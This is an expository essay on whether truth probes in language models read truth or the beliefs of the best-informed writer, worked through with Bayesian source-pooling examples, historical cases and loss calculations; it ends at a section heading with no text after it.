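# Truth or the best-informed writer: can we tell which one a language model represents?

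## What it means to ask whether a model tracks truth or its best-informed writer

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text, and it may represent the truth or only the beliefs of its best-informed writer. Most of what people write is true, so a model trained only on text can answer questions about geography or chemistry, but people also write down mistakes and copy the mistakes of others. In recent years researchers have found patterns inside these models that separate true statements from false ones. The natural interpretation is that such a pattern represents the model's own estimate of what is true, but it could also represent the model's estimate of what the most reliable writer on the subject believes. The two estimates agree for "Paris is in France" and for most of the other statements that researchers use.

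### Prediction, activations and probes

Given the words "New Orleans is in", a language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next: a high one to "Louisiana", a very low one to "banana". (Strictly it works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give this example and describe how a model gets good at the task. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers take a passage, say a Wikipedia article, and feed the model its opening. The model predicts what comes next, and the training procedure nudges the model's numbers so that the word which did come next would get a slightly higher probability another time. The quantity that this procedure reduces is the loss:

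loss = −log P(the word that came next)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 for the word that actually comes next gives a loss of about 0.1, a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The loss doesn't depend on whether the passage is right, so where a guidebook misstates a date, the loss is lowest for a model that predicts the misstatement. Developers usually then fine-tune the model towards answers that people or other AI systems rate highly, but these raters can be mistaken too. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) lists among the obvious reasons for scepticism that training puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the world, so any representation of it would have to arise as a means to better predictions.

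Between the input and the prediction, the model turns each word into a long list of numbers and revises that list in layer after layer of computation. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. The list that belongs to the last word of a sentence has drawn on all the words before it, so researchers usually look there for anything that concerns the sentence as a whole. Their instrument is the probe, a simple classifier that reads one property off the activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

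p = σ(w·a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Researchers fit w and b on statements they have labelled true or false, then test the probe on new ones. The probe receives only the activations, not the sentence itself. When it works, w gives a direction in the space of activations, with true statements towards one end and false statements towards the other, which people call a "truth direction".

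A working probe shows that a model's activations carry information about truth, which is a fairly weak finding. Goldstein and Levinstein trace the idea of carrying information to the philosopher Fred Dretske, for whom a state carries the information that something is so if its probability is 1 given the state and suitable background conditions. Other theorists require only that the state raise the probability, as smoke does for fire and a thermometer reading does for temperature. By this looser standard, a model's activations carry information about many things at once, including the facts and the people who wrote about them.

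Representing something takes more than holding information from which a probe can work it out, and the board game Othello gives a clear example. Li and colleagues, whose experiment Goldstein and Levinstein describe, trained a small model on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Probes on its activations could tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%. But the activations might have held only the list of moves, and the probes might have learned the rules during their own training and worked out the position from the moves. To test this, the experimenters edited the activations to flip a disc from black to white, leaving the moves unchanged. The model then produced moves that were legal only on the altered board, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts.

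The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, whose criteria Herrmann and Levinstein compare with their own, turns this into a general test. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses it for its task, and it could in principle misrepresent the property. The last condition rules out something like smoke, which carries information about fire but, unlike a belief, cannot be mistaken about it.

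Othello is easy in one respect, though, because a list of moves completely determines the board position, regardless of anyone's opinion. Most texts about the world, by contrast, have an author who might be wrong.

### From a fact to an activation

Take a lighthouse that is 34 metres tall. A surveyor measures it, misreads the tape and comes to believe that it is 31 metres tall. She puts 31 in a guidebook, other guidebook writers copy her, and the guidebooks end up in a model's training data, where pretraining adjusts the model to predict them. Years later someone feeds the model the sentence "The lighthouse is 31 metres tall." The activations that result depend on that sentence and on the numbers that pretraining left behind. The chain runs

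fact → writer's belief → text → activations

and a probe touches only the last link. Suppose that it returns 0.95. The activations may then carry the information that this wording resembles a lot of text, or that a competent writer would assert the sentence, or that the lighthouse is 31 metres tall on the evidence in the training data. With these guidebooks all of those come out the same, and the height is wrong. Had the surveyor read the tape properly, they would still have come out the same.

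Philosophers ran into this problem long before language models, when they asked what makes a thought of a dog be about a dog. The dog reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image sets off a state in the brain. Why is that state about the dog and not about the retinal image? Philosophers have no agreed answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, write the difficulty out in probabilities. In such a chain each link raises the probability of the links after it, and a nearer link "screens off" a farther one: once the nearer link is fixed, the farther one makes no more difference. For the lighthouse, with "text" standing for everything the model has received,

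P(activations | text, height) = P(activations | text)

Roche and Sober test eight theories that try to explain what a state is about using only probabilities and causes, along with 240 combinations of those theories. Each theory must imply that a thought caused by seeing a dog is about the dog rather than the retinal image. It must also allow that a distant fox can cause a mistaken thought of a dog, rather than a correct thought of a dog-or-fox. Some theories meet the first requirement and some meet the second, but none meets both. The theories concern perceptual belief, but if the result carries over to language models, no number of correlations between activations and facts will determine what the activations are about.

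*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) grants that a text-bound model has access to the world only through text, but argues that its states might still stand for real things, because a match between the model's internal structure and the world could explain its success with text. *Understanding AI* (2024) describes the contact between model and world as causal but indirect, running through human language. Indirect contact seems compatible with representing the world, since people see dogs by way of their retinas and their thoughts are about dogs, not retinas. But a language model's contact with the world runs through people, who, unlike retinas, can hold false beliefs for good reasons. Predicting what a writer believes is useful for predicting text even when the belief is false.

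Researchers can partly rule out the possibility that a probe reads only the text of a statement. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) finds that wording alone, without any activations, predicts truth at close to chance on most of the usual datasets. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's trained weights with random ones, and their probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. With the trained weights restored, the same probes scored 1.0. So a successful probe picks up something the model acquired in pretraining. It is less clear whether this goes beyond text. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may follow how coherent or likely a statement is, and *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that early layers seem to capture surface features.

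The writer's belief is harder to exclude because, to fit a probe, researchers need statements whose truth nobody seriously disputes, and well-informed writers believe those statements. Herrmann and Levinstein list some properties that coincide with truth on any usable dataset, including acceptance by the scientific community. Bao and colleagues concede that their probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective truth.

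### A thermometer and the person who reads it

A weather station sends out the temperature every hour as a text message. Either a wire connects the thermometer to the transmitter, or a keeper reads the thermometer, always correctly, and types in the number. A subscriber who receives 14, 15, 15 and 13 cannot tell which. A year of messages does not help, and Bayes' rule shows why:

odds after = odds before × P(message | wire) / P(message | keeper)

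Both arrangements give every message the same probability, so the fraction is 1, and multiplying by it for each of the year's 8,760 messages leaves the odds unchanged.

Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence at hand does not settle which of several accounts is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a correlation between violent video games and aggression in the playground. The correlation alone does not establish the causes, since something else, such as bullying, could produce both. The weather station differs in that the subscriber could in principle find out which account is right, for example by noticing that the messages stop whenever the keeper is on holiday.

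Both hypotheses predict that a probe will score high on settled statements, such as those about cities and chemical elements, so a rise from 99% to 99.9% favours neither. The richer standard that Herrmann and Levinstein propose for a belief-like representation may not help much. They ask for accuracy, coherence (a high value for a statement goes with a low value for its negation), uniformity (the same pattern works for cities and for plants) and use by the model. A quantity that carried the best-informed writer's belief could do well on all four. Such a writer is right about settled matters and rarely asserts a statement along with its denial. The pattern could be uniform because every field has a best-informed writer, and the model could use that writer's belief to predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein say that accuracy and coherence are each too weak alone, and it is not obvious that adding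 uniformity and use rules out the best-informed writer.

### Two hypotheses, two estimates

One hypothesis is that a model contains a truth variable, an internal quantity that encodes the model's own estimate of whether a statement is true, based on whatever evidence the training texts offer. The other is that it contains a best-source variable, which encodes the model's estimate of what the most reliable writer on the question believes. That writer depends on the question, and might be a pharmacist for a dose or a local resident for a bus route. A model might also contain both variables, or neither, or a truth variable for arithmetic and a best-source variable for history.

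Both variables are estimates based on the same texts. The model has no access to the lighthouse, so if every guidebook wrongly gives 31 metres, a truth variable will favour 31 as well. It is still a truth variable, but its evidence is bad. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that whoever controls a model's training data could in principle trick it into terrible beliefs.

Arithmetic ties the two together. Let s be the model's probability that the best-informed writer believes a statement. Let r₁ be the probability that the statement is true if that writer believes it, and r₀ the probability that it is true if the writer does not. Then a coherent estimate t of the statement's truth is

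t = r₁s + r₀(1 − s)

With s = 0.90, r₁ = 0.95 and r₀ = 0.20, t is 0.875, which no ordinary probe could reliably distinguish from 0.90. For an infallible writer (r₁ = 1, r₀ = 0), s and t are identical. The difference grows as r₁ falls, for instance because the texts contain evidence that the writer never saw. The training data might include a ship's log with an angle and a distance from which basic trigonometry would give 34 metres.

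Either a truth variable or a best-source variable would help a model predict text. Writers make different mistakes, and one efficient way to predict them all is to compute the answer a well-informed writer would give, then adjust it for whoever seems to be writing. A best-source variable would supply that answer. A truth variable helps when the next word depends on what happened rather than on what anyone already believed. If a chemist writes that she expects a solution to turn blue and then records the colour it turned, the chemistry predicts the recorded colour better than her expectation does. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a system that only predicts words could still track truth, and that some sceptics deny this because they confuse a system's goal with its means. Natural selection favours reproduction, yet it produced humans who get many things right. Their argument holds, but it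 supports the best-source variable equally, since that too would be a means to better predictions.

### Why the choice matters

If a model tracks only what its best-informed writer would say, a probe can never reveal more than that writer knew. The probe would still be useful. It could flag an answer about a dose that any good pharmacist would reject, and because the best-informed writer changes with the question, it would cover more subjects than any one person could. But it would fail on questions that nobody has answered, such as whether an untested compound is toxic. On those questions, the model's representation of what the best-informed writer would say would either have no firm value or match the field's current guess, and the probe's output would not show that it was a guess people had already made.

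Bao and colleagues raise this worry about hypothetical systems that surpass human intelligence. It also applies to research on eliciting latent knowledge, which looks for patterns in an AI's activations that match the truth even where people cannot check. A closely related problem in that research is that a reporter, a model trained to report what the AI knows, may learn to predict human answers instead. The failure would be hard to notice, because researchers can only score a probe on questions whose answers they have, and a probe of the best-source variable does well on those. For the lighthouse, it would return a high value for 31 metres. A probe of a truth variable, in a model that had used the ship's log, could score 34 above 31 even though no guidebook had printed 34.

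## Finding the questions on which truth and the best-informed writer disagree

To find out whether a model contains a truth variable or a best-source variable, researchers need questions to which the two would give different answers. The datasets they usually use contain hardly any. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), whose statements later experimenters have reused, uses sentences like "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four" and "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". An appendix states that the work does not attempt to distinguish true statements from uncontroversial ones, widely believed ones, or ones that educated people believe. The dataset does distinguish true statements from statements that are likely to appear in training data, so a probe must detect more than how common a sentence is to succeed on it.

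Most people, educated people, and the best-informed writer sometimes believe different things, so a question that one of them gets wrong may be one that another gets right.

### What a model might track instead of the truth

In the lighthouse example, the true height is 34 metres. Now suppose the model has a bigger library. Twelve guidebooks, all relying on the surveyor's misreading, give the height as 31 metres. An encyclopaedia, the most accurate publication in the library overall, gives 30. A pilot book, a manual for sailors entering harbours, is the most accurate publication on lighthouses and gives 33. Five ships' logs record angles and distances from which the height can be calculated as about 34.

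The majority view is what most writers say, here 31. A model that tracked it would be wrong wherever more writers believe a popular myth than its correction. The single best writer is the one with the highest overall accuracy, here the encyclopaedia. A model that tracked this writer would answer 30, and would follow the encyclopaedia even on bus routes. The best writer on each topic is a more plausible thing to track, and is what a best-source variable encodes. For the lighthouse, that is the pilot book, so the answer is 33.

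The pooled estimate is the probability of a statement given what all the writers said, with each writer weighted by reliability. It counts the twelve guidebooks as roughly one source, gives the pilot book more weight than the encyclopaedia, and includes the logs, which are each weak evidence but all point the same way. With sensible weights, 34 is the most probable answer, though 33 would be if the pilot book were reliable enough. A truth variable is the model's own attempt at this kind of estimate. A model that has only texts can't do better than to use all of them well, so when a truth variable and a best-source variable disagree, the reason will usually be that the other texts together outweigh the best writer.

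The last rival is the idealised source, an imagined writer with more evidence, time or skill than any real one. Its answer depends on how much of these we add. If the author of the pilot book had a week to read the logs, he would probably change his 33 to 34. If he had a ladder and a good tape measure, he would say 34 even without the logs. Each addition brings the imagined writer's belief closer to the truth, but it is harder to say whether any difference would remain in the end.

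### Five writers and a thousand questions

A small example shows how often the pool and the best writer disagree. Five writers answer yes/no questions, and each question is equally likely to have the answer yes or no. One writer, the specialist, is right 90% of the time, and the other four are each right 75% of the time. Their mistakes are independent.

By Bayes' rule, a writer with accuracy p who answers yes multiplies the odds of yes by p/(1 − p), and one who answers no divides them by the same number. That factor is 9 for the specialist and 3 for each of the others. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a weighted vote, in which each writer's weight is

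w = log( p / (1 − p) )

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) recounts Nitzan and Paroush's 1982 proof that no other way of combining the answers makes fewer errors if the writers are independent and their accuracies are known.

Since 9 is 3 × 3, the specialist counts exactly as much as two of the other writers. The pooled estimate depends only on how many of the other four agree with her.

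| How many of the four agree with the specialist | Share of questions | Pooled probability that the specialist is right |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.5% | 0.999 |
| 3 | 38.4% | 0.988 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 0.900 |
| 1 | 8.4% | 0.500 |
| 0 | 3.5% | 0.100 |

The pool's answer differs from the specialist's only when all four of the others disagree with her. This happens when she is right and all of them are wrong, with probability 0.9 × 0.25⁴ ≈ 0.0035, or when she is wrong and all of them are right, with probability 0.1 × 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.0316. The pool and the specialist therefore give opposite answers on about 35 questions in a thousand, of which the pool gets about 32 right and the specialist three or four. If exactly one of the four agrees with her, the pooled probability is exactly 0.5, which favors neither answer.

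Over all 1,000 questions, the specialist is right on 900 and the pool on about 928 (if it sides with her on ties). An imperfect probe could easily miss a gap of less than three percentage points, and the gap makes little difference to the training loss. On the 35 questions where they disagree, though, the pool is right 90% of the time and the specialist 10%. A researcher therefore gains much more from picking out those 35 than from adding another ten thousand at random. To pick them out, the researcher must know what each writer said.

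A simple majority, with one vote per writer, overrules the specialist whenever at least three of the other four oppose her, which happens on 12% of questions. It is right on 92.8% of all questions, as often as the pool, because it is right half the time on the questions where it overrules her and the pool does not. In this group, accuracy alone could not distinguish a model that gave each writer an equal vote from one that weighted the votes. In other groups it could. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Romaniega Sancho, 2021) gives an example with two voters who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. Following one of the two best voters gives 90% accuracy, a simple majority about 87.7% and a weighted majority about 92.7%. The weaker voters help the weighted majority by breaking the tie when the two strong ones disagree, but in the simple majority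 they sometimes outvote both. It's worth doing this arithmetic before an experiment, because which rival hypotheses a set of questions can distinguish depends on the writers' accuracies.

### When the writers copy one another

Now suppose that the four weaker writers all copy their answers from one source, which is right 75% of the time. Together they multiply the odds by only 3, whereas four independent writers who agreed would multiply them by 81. If the four oppose the specialist, the odds are 9 to 3 in her favour, and the pooled probability that she is right is 0.75. If they agree with her, it is 0.964. The probability varies, but her answer is always the more likely one, so collecting more questions won't turn up any on which the pool and the specialist disagree.

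The majority view does much worse here. The copies disagree with the specialist on 30% of questions, outvote the specialist every time, and are right in only a quarter of those cases. A model that pooled the answers without accounting for the copying would make the same mistakes, with 90% confidence each time.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, detect copying between sources from their shared mistakes. In their example, five databases list the employers of five researchers. Only one database is right throughout, and two copy a third. A plain vote among the three independent databases gets four researchers right and ends in a three-way tie on the fifth. Adding the two copiers makes the vote wrong on three of the five. Each researcher has one true employer and many possible false ones, so two independent databases will rarely list the same false one. If two databases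 do so repeatedly, one has probably copied the other. Dong et al. use this to calculate a probability of copying for each pair of databases, and they reduce the copiers' votes accordingly.

Shared errors can reveal that writers copied, but *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that this clue disappears when they copy someone good, because what they share is then mostly true. This is a problem here because the best-informed writer is the one people have most reason to copy. If ten textbooks agree with the specialist, they could be ten independent confirmations or only one, and the texts may look the same either way. Neither the model nor the researcher could then work out exactly what the pooled answer should be.

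Writers can also err together without copying, because they trained in the same place or use the same faulty instrument. Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority of independent voters, each slightly better than a coin toss, becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that this breaks down when the voters share causes of error. If shared circumstances can push the group below chance, the majority's error rate stays above some minimum however many voters are added. With a correlation of only 0.1 between votes, the vote share of a thousand voters varies as much as that of about ten independent ones. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14, each member right 70% of the time. Independent members would all be wrong together on about one question in twenty million. With a correlation of 0.5, they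 would all be wrong on about one in 66, and their verdicts on those questions would look exactly like their verdicts on easy ones.

### Whether models weigh their sources

A model that can't tell good sources from bad could represent the majority view, but none of the other rivals. Some evidence suggests that training on text is enough to teach a model the difference. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of famous people with random strings and fine-tuned a small model on two kinds of text: definitions, which said whom a string stood for, and questions with answers about these people. Each definition began with a random tag. Definitions with one tag always matched the answers, and definitions with another tag never did. They then trained the model on new definitions, some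 with each tag, without any answers to check them against. Afterwards, the model did better on questions about the strings whose definitions had the reliable tag.

The effect was small and appeared only in models with at least about a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The experimenters also could not explain why the model, when asked directly whom a string stood for, did even better on definitions under a third tag it had never seen before. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that in experiments like this the model infers a source's reliability from how well its statements fit the rest of the data. If that's right, the inference is as useful for computing a best-source variable as for computing a truth variable, since picking the best writer and weighting all writers both require knowing who is reliable.

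In a dialogue on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, the researcher Owain Evans favors the pooling explanation. He thinks that a model answering without step-by-step reasoning combines many human answers, weighted by relevance and by how much their sources resemble truthful ones. On this view, a model can answer better than most individual writers without evaluating any evidence. Evans calls some of this speculative. He says that pooling fails when nearly all writers share a bias, and that a pure vote among remembered texts can't be the whole explanation, because models answer elementary mathematics questions they have never seen.

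### Questions that can separate the two

To use a separating question, the researcher has to know something that the best-informed writer in the training data did not. If the researcher looked the answer up, whoever wrote it down may well be that writer. There are several ways around this.

One way to find such questions is to look for facts that no writer stated but that many texts jointly imply. *Group Decisions based on Confidence Weighted Majority Voting* (2020) describes three people who must decide whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two pieces of incriminating evidence, and each also knows a different piece that points to innocence. Suppose the odds start even and each piece of evidence changes them by a factor of 3. Each person then arrives at odds of 3 to 1 for guilt and says "guilty". Pooling the three verdicts as if they were independent gives 27 to 1 for guilt.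 Pooling the evidence gives two incriminating pieces against three exonerating ones, so the odds are 3 to 1 for innocence.

If the three people publish only their verdicts, a model can't do better than "guilty". If they also publish what they know, a truth variable could have the value "not guilty" even though every writer in the corpus says "guilty". This is the cleanest kind of separating question, because the truth variable would differ from the majority, the single best writer and the best writer on the topic.

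Real literatures contain such cases. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* recounts that the information scientist Don Swanson called them "undiscovered public knowledge", meaning published findings that bear on each other but lie in fields whose researchers don't read one another. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* describes his first example, from 1986. One set of papers reported that patients with Raynaud's disease, a disorder of the circulation, tend to have thick blood and platelets that clump. Another reported that a component of fish oil reduces both. No one had connected the two until Swanson did, mostly by comparing titles. For a model trained on the medical literature up to 1985, "fish oil may help people with Raynaud's disease" would have been a fair separating question. The best writer on Raynaud's disease had no view on fish oil,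 while someone who had read everything would have thought it fairly likely to help. Swanson had only a hypothesis when he published, though, so a high value would show that the model had combined the texts, not that fish oil works.

Models can sometimes combine facts scattered across their training documents, and researchers can create such documents themselves. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned a model on only the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris, although the paper describes this ability as unreliable.

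Calculations that nobody wrote down work in a similar way. Probably no text before this one says that 6,841 × 7,393 = 50,575,513, though a researcher can check it in a second. If no writer held a belief about the product, a model that scores this answer above 50,575,413 can't be recalling one. But any competent bookkeeper could have worked out the same answer, so the question doesn't distinguish truth from a best-source variable that covers what the best writer would say after doing the calculation. Such calculations can therefore rule out that a model only looks up writers' beliefs, but not that it predicts what a careful writer would conclude.

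Outcomes after the last text avoid that objection, because no calculation would have told a writer in June what wheat cost in December. Neither variable can contain the outcome, so one would hold the best forecaster's forecast and the other the pool's. In December the researcher can check both against the actual price, which nobody could have copied from the earlier texts. A single question proves little, since either forecast may be right by luck. Over many questions the five-writer arithmetic applies, and the useful questions are those on which nearly everyone disagreed with the best forecaster.

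Errors that experts once shared are the most tempting source of questions, because history supplies plenty of them. One example is the number of chromosomes in a human cell. Ferguson-Smith (2015), in *History and evolution of cytogenetics*, reports that Theophilus Painter concluded in the early 1920s that the number was 48, although he noted in 1923 that his best cells showed only 46. Over the next 33 years, at least 40 studies reported the same number, 48. As late as 1952, Tao-Chiuh Hsu counted 48 in all four of his skin cells and in 91 of 124 spleen cells, and 46 in only 11 of the spleen cells, according to *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation*. During that work, Hsu accidentally discovered a salt-solution treatment that spreads chromosomes apart, making them easier to count. Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan used that treatment on cultured cells in 1956 and found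 46.

A model that had read everything up to 1955 would probably have favoured 48, as the best-informed writer did, even if it represented truth. Forty studies supported 48, while the evidence for 46 was Painter's remark about his best cells and a handful of Hsu's cells. A very good reader might have noticed that the studies shared their methods, discounted them and raised the chance of 46 a little. If a probe of such a model returned 48, the result would fit both hypotheses. If it returned 46, that would be strong evidence for a truth variable, because no leading writer of the time believed it. For a balanced test, researchers need old errors that the evidence then in print was already enough to refute.

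Sometimes the best-informed writers knew the truth and didn't publish it. For *The Devil they Knew* (2023), Gaber, Bero and Woodruff reviewed 39 internal documents from DuPont and 3M, the largest makers of PFAS, a family of chemicals found in non-stick pans and stain-resistant fabrics. By 1970 the companies knew that these chemicals were "highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when ingested", about forty years before the public health community did. In 1980, 3M's medical director published a study that found the chemicals in workers' blood, but he reported no ill effects from them.

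A model trained on the public texts of 1980 would have had only such statements from the best-informed writers. If it took them at face value, its best-source variable would have had the value "harmless". A truth variable could have had the value "toxic" if it gave more weight to other publications, such as a 1965 paper on fever among people exposed to Teflon fumes or a 1973 test in which a hot coated pan killed quail and parakeets. The two variables would then have differed because the manufacturers concealed what they knew. But the model might have inferred that the manufacturers knew more than they published, and then its best-source variable would have had the value "toxic" as well. So a probe that returned "toxic" would show that the model doesn't simply follow what well-informed people assert, but not whether it had estimated the toxicity or the manufacturers' private opinion of it.

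### Why a corrected error stops separating

Asking a present-day model about human chromosomes without using the old texts can't distinguish the two hypotheses. The best-informed writer is the best one in the whole training corpus, which now includes Tjio and Levan and the biology textbooks written since. A truth variable and a best-source variable would therefore both give 46, and so would the probe.

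For a few years after a correction, the question can still show whether a model follows the majority. In 1957 dozens of studies had reported 48 human chromosomes and only a couple of papers had reported 46, so a model of that date that answered 46 would not have been following the majority. Today the majority also accepts 46, so the question no longer works as this test.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* sorts statements by whether they are true today and whether a historical figure would have accepted them, which could easily seem to separate truth from the best-informed writer. "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" is false but would have seemed true to Darwin, and other statements are true but would have seemed false to him. The experimenters fine-tuned one model to speak as such figures and then applied a truth probe, on a scale where 0 is the average for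 false statements and 1 the average for true ones. Falsehoods that the figure would have believed averaged 0.43, and statements that were accepted then and are still true averaged 0.86. Fine-tuning had raised the average for those falsehoods by only 0.05.

So the probe's output mostly doesn't depend on whom the model is impersonating, which is evidence against the idea that it tracks the speaker's beliefs. But this doesn't show whether the probe tracks truth or the beliefs of today's best-informed writer, because the two agree in all of the experimenters' categories. A modern physicist, for example, knows there is no aether. To make truth and the best-informed writer disagree, researchers have to remove text that corrects the old belief from the training data, as they do when they build a time-locked model.

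### Questions that cannot separate the two

For some questions there is nothing to take out. The lighthouse was one of these while the surveyor's misreading was the only evidence, since both variables were then 31. When all the evidence shares an error, both variables take the same wrong value. In hindsight this can look just like the chromosome case, but the difference is whether anything in print gave evidence against the error, as Painter's remark did.

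Facts that left no trace in text cause a similar problem. Suppose someone asks whether the lighthouse keeper ate herring for breakfast on 3 March 1851. The keeper is the best-informed writer because he was there, but he never wrote it down. The model can only estimate the answer from what keepers usually ate. If it gives a probability of 0.4 that he ate herring, it must also give about 0.4 that he believed he did, because people nearly always know what they have just eaten.

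Writers settle some questions themselves. "Accommodate" has two m's because people who write English spell it that way, and no further fact could show them all to be wrong. The same goes for the meanings of most words. In fiction a single author decides, so Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street because Arthur Conan Doyle wrote that he does. Some of these questions can distinguish one rival from another, since most casual writers may disagree with the dictionary about a commonly misspelled word. But none of them can distinguish truth from the belief of the right writer, because that belief makes the statement true. Even when Conan Doyle put Watson's war wound in the shoulder in one book and in the leg in another, no fact outside the books could settle which was right.

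The remaining case is harder to recognise, because the writer can be wrong and the truth is independent of what he believes. It arises when the best writer's word is the only evidence there is. Let s again be the model's probability that the writer believes a statement, and suppose that he is right 90% of the time whichever answer he gives. The earlier formula for a coherent estimate t of the statement's truth becomes

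t = 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.8s

If the model's probability s that he believes a statement is 0.99, its probability t that the statement is true is 0.892. If s is 0.5, t is 0.5, and if s is 0.01, t is 0.108. Because t rises whenever s does, the two rank any list of statements in the same order, and they always fall on the same side of 0.5. A linear probe can't separate them either, because t is s multiplied by one constant plus another. If a probe can read s off the activations, it can read t off them in the same direction. Within a subject where one writer is the only source, "the model represents what he believes" and "the model represents what is true" describe the same numbers on two scales.

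Comparing subjects might distinguish the two variables. Suppose a second subject's only writer is right 75% of the time, so that t = 0.25 + 0.5s. If the model is 99% confident that he believes a statement, t is 0.745, compared with 0.892 for the better writer's statement. A best-source variable would be 0.99 for both statements, while a truth variable would be lower for the weaker writer's statement. The test would depend on a modest difference in signal strength, and it would require the model to be equally confident about what the two writers believe. A model trained on little of the weaker writer's work may be less confident about his opinions, which would also lower its best-source variable for his statement.

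## What next-word prediction rewards

Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters to lower its loss, so it will tend to produce a truth variable instead of a best-source variable only if the truth variable lowers the loss more or is easier for training to reach. On most text, both variables lower the loss equally.

### Two variables with the same loss

The loss on a passage is the sum of −log P over its words, so it depends only on the probabilities the model gives those words. Suppose two models are trained on the twelve guidebooks that give the lighthouse's height as 31 metres, and on nothing else about it. One model computes a truth variable and the other a best-source variable. Both variables favour 31, so both models can give "31" the same probability wherever a text mentions the height, in which case their losses are identical. Adding a thousand more guidebooks with the same mistake would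 not make the losses differ.

The two variables can support the same predictions even when their values differ. If one writer is the only source on a subject and is right 90% of the time, the truth variable t equals 0.1 + 0.8s, where s is the best-source variable. A model's later layers can multiply a number by a constant and add another constant, so a model that computes s can make the same predictions as one that computes t. Computing t gives a lower loss than computing s only if t carries information about the coming words that s lacks.

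Even if the two variables give equal losses, training may produce one more often than the other, because it starts from random numbers and moves in small steps, which makes some calculations easier to reach than others. A best-source variable requires the model to find the best-informed writer on each question and store that writer's answer, while a truth variable requires it to combine everyone's answers without singling anyone out. It isn't obvious which is easier.

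### When later text records the outcome

The losses differ when a text records something its writer couldn't copy from the best-informed person. A newspaper prints a prediction for a match on Friday and the score on Sunday. A laboratory report ends in a table of measurements, and a shopkeeper's list of prices ends in a total. To predict these results well, a model has to estimate them, and any evidence that the best-informed writer overlooked will help.

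The five-writer example shows by how much. The specialist is right 90% of the time and the four others 75% of the time. Suppose the model knows all five answers and comes to a text that records the correct one. If it follows the specialist, it gives her answer a probability of 0.9. On the separating questions, where all four others contradict her, she is right only 10% of the time, so the model's average loss is

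0.1 × (−log 0.9) + 0.9 × (−log 0.1) ≈ 2.08

A model that bets on the pool gives her answer a probability of 0.1 on these questions. Its average loss is

0.1 × (−log 0.1) + 0.9 × (−log 0.9) ≈ 0.33

The bet on the pool lowers the loss by about 1.76 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural) on each separating question. Only 35 questions in a thousand are separating, so the average reduction over all questions is about 0.06 nats.

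The pool also helps on questions where it doesn't reverse the specialist's answer. When three or four of the others agree with her, a model can be more than 90% sure, and when only one does, it should be undecided. With these questions included, the total reduction in loss is about 0.16 nats per question, roughly half the average loss of a model that follows the specialist. Words that record outcomes are a small part of any corpus, so the effect on total training loss is small, but training favours using the other writers even when they hardly ever change the answer. If all four copy one source, no question is separating and the reduction falls to about 0.05 nats, all of it from better-judged confidence.

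A recorded outcome is itself something a person wrote. When the surveyor misread her tape, a model that predicted 34 metres for her notebook would have had a higher loss than one that predicted 31. Training on recorded outcomes therefore rewards a model for predicting what observers write after they have looked, which matches the truth to the extent that they look carefully. What they write differs from what the best-informed writer believed beforehand because the observers have one more piece of evidence.

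### When later text quotes the best writer

Most people who mention the height of a lighthouse have looked it up, probably in the book they trust most. If later text instead repeats a specialist's answer, a model that gave that answer a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one that gave it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30.

| On a separating question, the later text | Average loss, betting on the specialist | Average loss, betting on the pool | Better bet |
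|---|---|---|---|
| records the outcome | 2.08 | 0.33 | the pool, by 1.76 |
| repeats the specialist's answer | 0.11 | 2.30 | the specialist, by 2.20 |

Suppose that a share q of the later texts record the outcome, that the rest quote the specialist, and that the model can't tell which kind is coming. On separating questions, betting on the pool is better only if

1.76q > 2.20(1 − q)

so more than five in nine of the texts must record outcomes. A model could also hedge. If the two kinds of text are equally common, the probability of her answer that minimises the loss is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55, which matches neither variable.

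The wording often shows whether a quotation or an outcome comes next. A quotation usually follows "according to the handbook", and an outcome usually follows "we measured". A model with both a best-source variable and a truth variable could use the best writer's answer after the first phrase and the pooled estimate after the second, which would give it a lower loss than a model with only one of the variables. Next-word prediction therefore rewards a large enough model for having a truth variable in addition to a best-source variable, but not instead of one.

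### One hidden bit in four tokens

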